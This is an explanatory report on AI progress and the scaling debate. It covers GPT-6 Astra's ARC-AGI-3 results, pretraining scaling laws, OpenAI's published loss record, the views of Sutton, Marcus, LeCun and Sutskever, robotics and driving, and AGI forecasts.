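Even if Astra had no special preparation, its training text included a lot about games, puzzles and algebra. Counting actions measures how much a model has to learn once a game begins, but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes both, so under that definition Astra's lead over the median player does not show that it learns more efficiently than people.

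### Cost and the question of AGI

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid people $115 for a 90-minute session, about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. If people finish 42% of games, as they did in the public set, a completed game costs about $35. Astra was roughly ten times as expensive, though the real difference may be smaller because the hidden games are harder. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a player's brain uses in a session. That much electricity would cost 0.6 cents, but this isn't comparable with Astra's price, which covers far more than electricity.

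A low-scoring run can cost more than a high-scoring one. In the Standard set-up, Astra's run with no reasoning cost $49,791 and scored 35.2%, while the run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%.

ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It did not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed goals. They are also deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a player can learn a rule from a single observation. Outside such games, the same push may or may not make a cup fall, and often nobody has decided what counts as winning. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of whether AI can improve itself.

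In 2024 Chollet offered a more general criterion, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra does not meet it, because people still did far better than it did on the everyday physical and spatial questions that Guo and colleagues asked.

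## Whether scaling existing methods closes the gap

GPT-6 Astra mastered almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 games but got only about half of the everyday physical questions right. Some researchers expect more data, computing power and the same kind of training to close gaps like this, while others think it will take new methods. They disagree partly because people use the word "scaling" for three different things.

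### Three kinds of scaling

- Larger pretraining: the developer uses more text, parameters or computing power to train a model to predict the next token.
- More reinforcement learning: after pretraining, the model tries to solve problems, and training rewards the attempts that succeed.
- More computation per answer: the finished model writes longer chains of reasoning or tries many solutions. This doesn't change its parameters.

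OpenAI's o3 solved more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it used more computation to sample more solutions to each one, though at a much higher cost. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and the older GPT-4o were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. But o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

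The best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Companies turned to reasoning models at roughly that time, and they increased reinforcement learning and computation per answer over the same few months, so the index can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, a set of programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks of that kind, so its benefits may be narrower than the index suggests.

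Using more computation per answer can raise scores but soon become too expensive to continue. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* that such increases do not account for most of the recent improvement.

These distinctions affect who was right. Someone who said in 2023 that larger pretraining would not be enough could point to reasoning models as the new method that was needed. But by 2026, reinforcement learning on reasoning was itself an existing method that companies were scaling.

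### The scaling law for prediction error

Pretraining has the best-understood relationship between computing power and results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and several colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows. A common form of the law is

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

- *L* is the loss, the average penalty for the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.
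- *L*₀ is the irreducible loss. Even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose.
- *C* is the computing power used in training.
- *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from training runs.

The second part of the formula is the reducible error. Suppose *b* is 0.05, about the value that Kaplan and his colleagues found. Using ten times the computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, so it falls by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times (2^20) the computing power.

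The exponent depends on the data and on how researchers fit the curve. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the irreducible loss separately, and their figures imply an exponent of about 0.15. With that exponent, ten times the computing power would cut the reducible loss by about 30%. Under either estimate, each further improvement of the same size takes more computing power than the one before.

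### Why a lower loss does not reveal which abilities will appear

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem has 1,000 tokens, and only one states the crucial idea. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by ln 90 ≈ 4.5, but the average over the whole solution falls by only 0.0045. A model could reduce the average by the same amount by predicting punctuation slightly better.

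Long tasks can also make steady progress look sudden to someone who tests only the whole task. If a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right, a success rate of 80% per step gives about a 1% chance of finishing. At 95% per step the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%.

A scaling law can forecast a model's loss before anyone trains it, without forecasting what the model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "transformative capabilities" from the next improvement in loss but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

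A model can also be highly capable despite a high loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to real text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He argued that modern AI mostly uses intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, and that AI companies should track model loss together.

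OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own projects that it had kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average next-token penalty calculated with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.91 therefore means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

| Stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
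|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further new abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists these losses. The differences look small, but they multiply over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the actual text a probability e^15, or about three million, times as high as a model with a loss of 0.91.

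METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. For example, with a reducible error of 0.40, an exponent of 0.05 and a tenfold increase in computing power every year, the loss falls by 0.044 in the first year and 0.039 in the second.

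Progress was uneven during the slow period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about 0.08 apart, more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate, but OpenAI released them within about a year of each other. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. OpenAI's models became far more capable in those years, so nearly all of that progress must have come from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning.

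Some of the pattern may be due to how OpenAI measured it. The loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 100. If one tokenizer divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, the losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. The philosopher Toby Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov found that code, web text and other material gave similar results for publicly available models, so testing on code may not matter much.

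### Larger training runs or better methods

The record refutes the idea that pretraining had stopped improving, but it doesn't show why the improvement sped up. Raschka said he would like to see the losses plotted against computing power instead of dates. That chart would show whether the new models lie on the old scaling curve or below it.

The scaling formula gives very different answers depending on how much of the loss is irreducible. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the computing power, which is a plausible increase over three years. With an irreducible loss of 0.50, the same reduction would take about 9,000 times the computing power, and part of the improvement would almost certainly have to come from better methods.

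One piece of evidence points to model size. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. OpenAI was therefore able to lower the loss by using a bigger model a year before the acceleration.

A forum user called gw offers an ordinary explanation for the timing in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips grew. Once it solved the problems, it could use two years of research and the spare computing power almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming together. If gw is right, the steep line is partly delayed progress that would otherwise have been spread over 2024 and 2025, and the line should flatten.

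Better methods can do a lot. The company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that better methods let it match a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computing power. When it scaled up those methods with ten times more computing power, it got a lower loss than any publicly available model.

It may be impossible to divide the credit for progress exactly between new ideas and computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods whose benefits grow with scale. In its invented example, a new design is as useful as having 1.1 times the computing power in a small training run, and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger. Researchers who tried it only on small models might discard it. The gain at large scale requires both the idea and the computing power, so it can't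 be credited to either alone.

Researchers also need computing power to test ideas for new methods. This came up in a dispute over why Anthropic's progress had, according to METR, roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's view that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that the company would also have bought more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the increase below half. He used a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46%.

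Anthropic's speedup has another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and that each may have done so because it moved to large-scale reinforcement learning. Such a change happens once, so it wouldn't keep making progress faster.

Ivanov estimated how capability depends on pretraining loss and release date in 19 publicly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) therefore came from something other than better prediction. That makes it hard to accept Pachocki's view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction,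 at least for open models, though average scores don't directly measure surprising abilities.

The OpenAI record is therefore good evidence that the present approach, with continual improvements, was still producing progress in 2026, but weak evidence that scaling up the methods of 2023 could have produced the same results.

### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers had built human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech and vision. This helped at first, but programs that relied on search or learning overtook these programs as computers became cheaper.

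Some of the research on objects and relations fits this pattern. FiLM beat the Relation Network on CLEVR without a built-in step for comparing pairs, and vision transformers, which have no slots, learned a good deal about which patches belong to the same object.

But the winning methods have built-in assumptions too. People designed convolution around what they knew about pictures, and they designed attention to compare every token with every other. Locatello's theorem also shows that a method with no assumptions can't learn the true factors behind a set of pictures. A defender of the lesson can protect it unfairly by calling an assumption "general" when it works and "human knowledge" when it doesn't. The more useful version of the lesson is that weak assumptions do better than detailed ones as computing power grows.

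Sutton doesn't treat language models as a clear success for his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they depend on what people have written and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. So his essay supports using more computation, but not scaling up text pretraining in particular.

If a system with detailed built-in knowledge of objects still outperformed a general system after both received a thousand times more computing power, that would be strong evidence against Sutton's view. The Schema Network's lead on altered versions of Breakout does not provide that evidence, because the system it was compared with had very little training.

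### Marcus and built-in symbols

Gary Marcus argues that a general system needs machinery for symbols and variables, along with some built-in knowledge of the world. He has used a simple experiment since the 1990s to make the point. A network learns to copy binary numbers, but every number in training is even, so the last digit is always 0:

- 0010 becomes 0010
- 0110 becomes 0110
- 1010 becomes 1010

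A person who is then shown 1111 answers 1111, but the simple networks that Marcus tested tended to answer 1110. They had a separate output for each digit, and training had never pushed the last one towards 1. A program with a variable avoids this error, because "output *x*" works for any *x*.

Networks can learn something close to variables. Llama3-70B marks words as A or B and reasons with those roles, and Li and Webb found that small networks do this reliably if the training data is varied enough. Nobody built those roles into the networks. Marcus's early experiment tested a particular design with narrow data, so it doesn't show what every network must do.

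Marcus has a good answer, though, because many of the most impressive recent results come from networks that use symbolic tools. GPT-4 matched people on problems with shuffled alphabets only when it could run code, and a proof checker confirms each step of a formal proof by fixed rules. If a network needs such tools to be reliable, the complete system is a hybrid, which is what he recommended.

The claim that designers must put symbols inside the network looks much weaker than it did in 2018, while the claim that reliable reasoning benefits from explicit symbols looks stronger. To test the remaining disagreement, researchers could give a model rules to apply to material far outside its training, without access to code or other tools. Consistent success would count against Marcus, but only if he accepted in advance that a model's own written reasoning doesn't count as a symbolic tool.

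### LeCun and the limits of text

Yann LeCun, who helped design V-JEPA, argues that predicting text cannot produce a model of the physical world. After leaving Meta, he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to build world models that learn from video and other sensory data.

One of LeCun's arguments compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives roughly 10^14 bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. On this view, the child's data is also about the world rather than about what people say.

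However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much someone can learn from data. One second of video is nearly the same as the next, while a sentence can state a fact that took centuries to discover. Blind children also learn from far less sensory data that objects are solid and continue to exist when unperceived. LeCun replies that repetition is useful because a system that learns by prediction needs regular patterns to predict.

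He has also argued that errors must build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that errors are permanent, which is wrong for reasoning models because they can detect a mistake and correct it. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof would have been practically impossible otherwise.

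Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagrees with LeCun about problems that can be solved on paper. There is good reason to treat these problems separately, because everything needed to state, solve and check them can be written down, so a system that learns from text is not missing any of the evidence. The mathematics of 2026 fits this well. It is much weaker evidence about tasks like picking up a wet glass, where the important information is in the grip and never gets written down.

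Everyday physical questions are a better test of LeCun's claim. Astra still does far worse than people on them, which fits his view, but it scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model. These models train on pictures as well as text, so their progress can't be credited to text alone. LeCun's alternative is also unproven, since V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance on IntPhys 2. He would be wrong if a model trained almost entirely on text could match people on new physical problems or guide a robot through unfamiliar housework.

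### Driving and housework

LeCun often illustrates the gap by pointing out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time they are asked.

Machines can now drive, but they still make strange mistakes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, the cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California barred them from freeways that month after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

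Waymo's record shows that machines can drive well, but it doesn't refute LeCun's point about learning. Twenty hours of lessons at 30 miles an hour cover 600 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven 450,000 times as far without a driver. Most of those miles were driven as a service rather than for training, so the ratio doesn't measure learning speed. But Waymo spent many years on engineering, test drives and simulation before the service grew large. Its system is also narrow, because nothing it has learned would help it load a dishwasher.

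The teenager also has seventeen years of watching, walking and riding in cars before the first lesson, just as Ullman had decades of experience before first playing Frostbite. A fairer comparison would be with a machine that learns broadly first and then needs only hours of practice. V-JEPA 2 has done this for simple movements of a robot arm, learning first from internet video and then from a small amount of robot video, but nobody has shown the same for driving in traffic.

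Household robots also benefit from broad training. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a system that controls robots with arms and wheels. It put away dishes and tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company had collected about 400 hours of data from such robots doing housework in around 100 homes, but most of the training examples came from elsewhere, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. The system was built on a vision-language model, so training on text and pictures evidently helped it do physical work.

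However, it was slow and made mistakes that a child would not. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household robot called NEO in October 2025 and planned to have human operators remotely control it for chores it could not do. Both examples are more than a year old, so the same limits may not apply at the end of 2026. But they show that the thing to look for is a robot that does unfamiliar chores in an unfamiliar home, with no remote operator and only a few demonstrations.

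### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was one of the strongest early believers in scaling. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing but the supply of internet data was not. In November 2025 he told Patel that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. His main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

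Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers train them on huge numbers of problems like those in the tests. Chollet draws a similar distinction in his definition of intelligence.

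The OpenAI record is hard to reconcile with the forecast about pretraining, because loss fell faster in 2026 than in any earlier period METR measured, even though there was still only one internet to train on. But if better methods were the main cause, the record supports what the forecaster said about research. To judge this, both sides need to know how much computing power OpenAI used.

The evidence on generalisation is mixed. The vision-language models trained on block towers did well on the tasks they were trained on but could not reliably transfer the skill to a slightly different task. But the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is hard to explain if models generalise very poorly, unless developers had trained them on many similar games. Better evidence against Sutskever's view than any benchmark with a public format would be a model that learned an unfamiliar job with about as much practice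 as a new employee gets, and with nothing similar in its earlier training.

### Surveys and forecasts

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before GPT-5, ARC-AGI-3 and the acceleration in pretraining loss. They also chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field.

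Forecasts from late 2026 sound very different:

- Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was expecting AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

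Legg and Hassabis work for a company that sells AI, so their forecasts call for some caution, though they also know about results that outsiders don't. The AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI models, but it had to shorten its earlier forecasts sharply, which shows how uncertain such dates are.

The AAAI asked whether current approaches would be enough, while the forecasters said when AGI would arrive by any route, so the survey and the forecasts don't directly contradict each other. Hassabis said in 2025 that one or two more major breakthroughs might be necessary. The AI Futures Project bases its dates mainly on evidence that AI is already speeding up research, so it expects new methods. Someone could therefore agree with the 76% about scaling and with Legg about the date if they thought researchers or AI systems would find the missing methods quickly.
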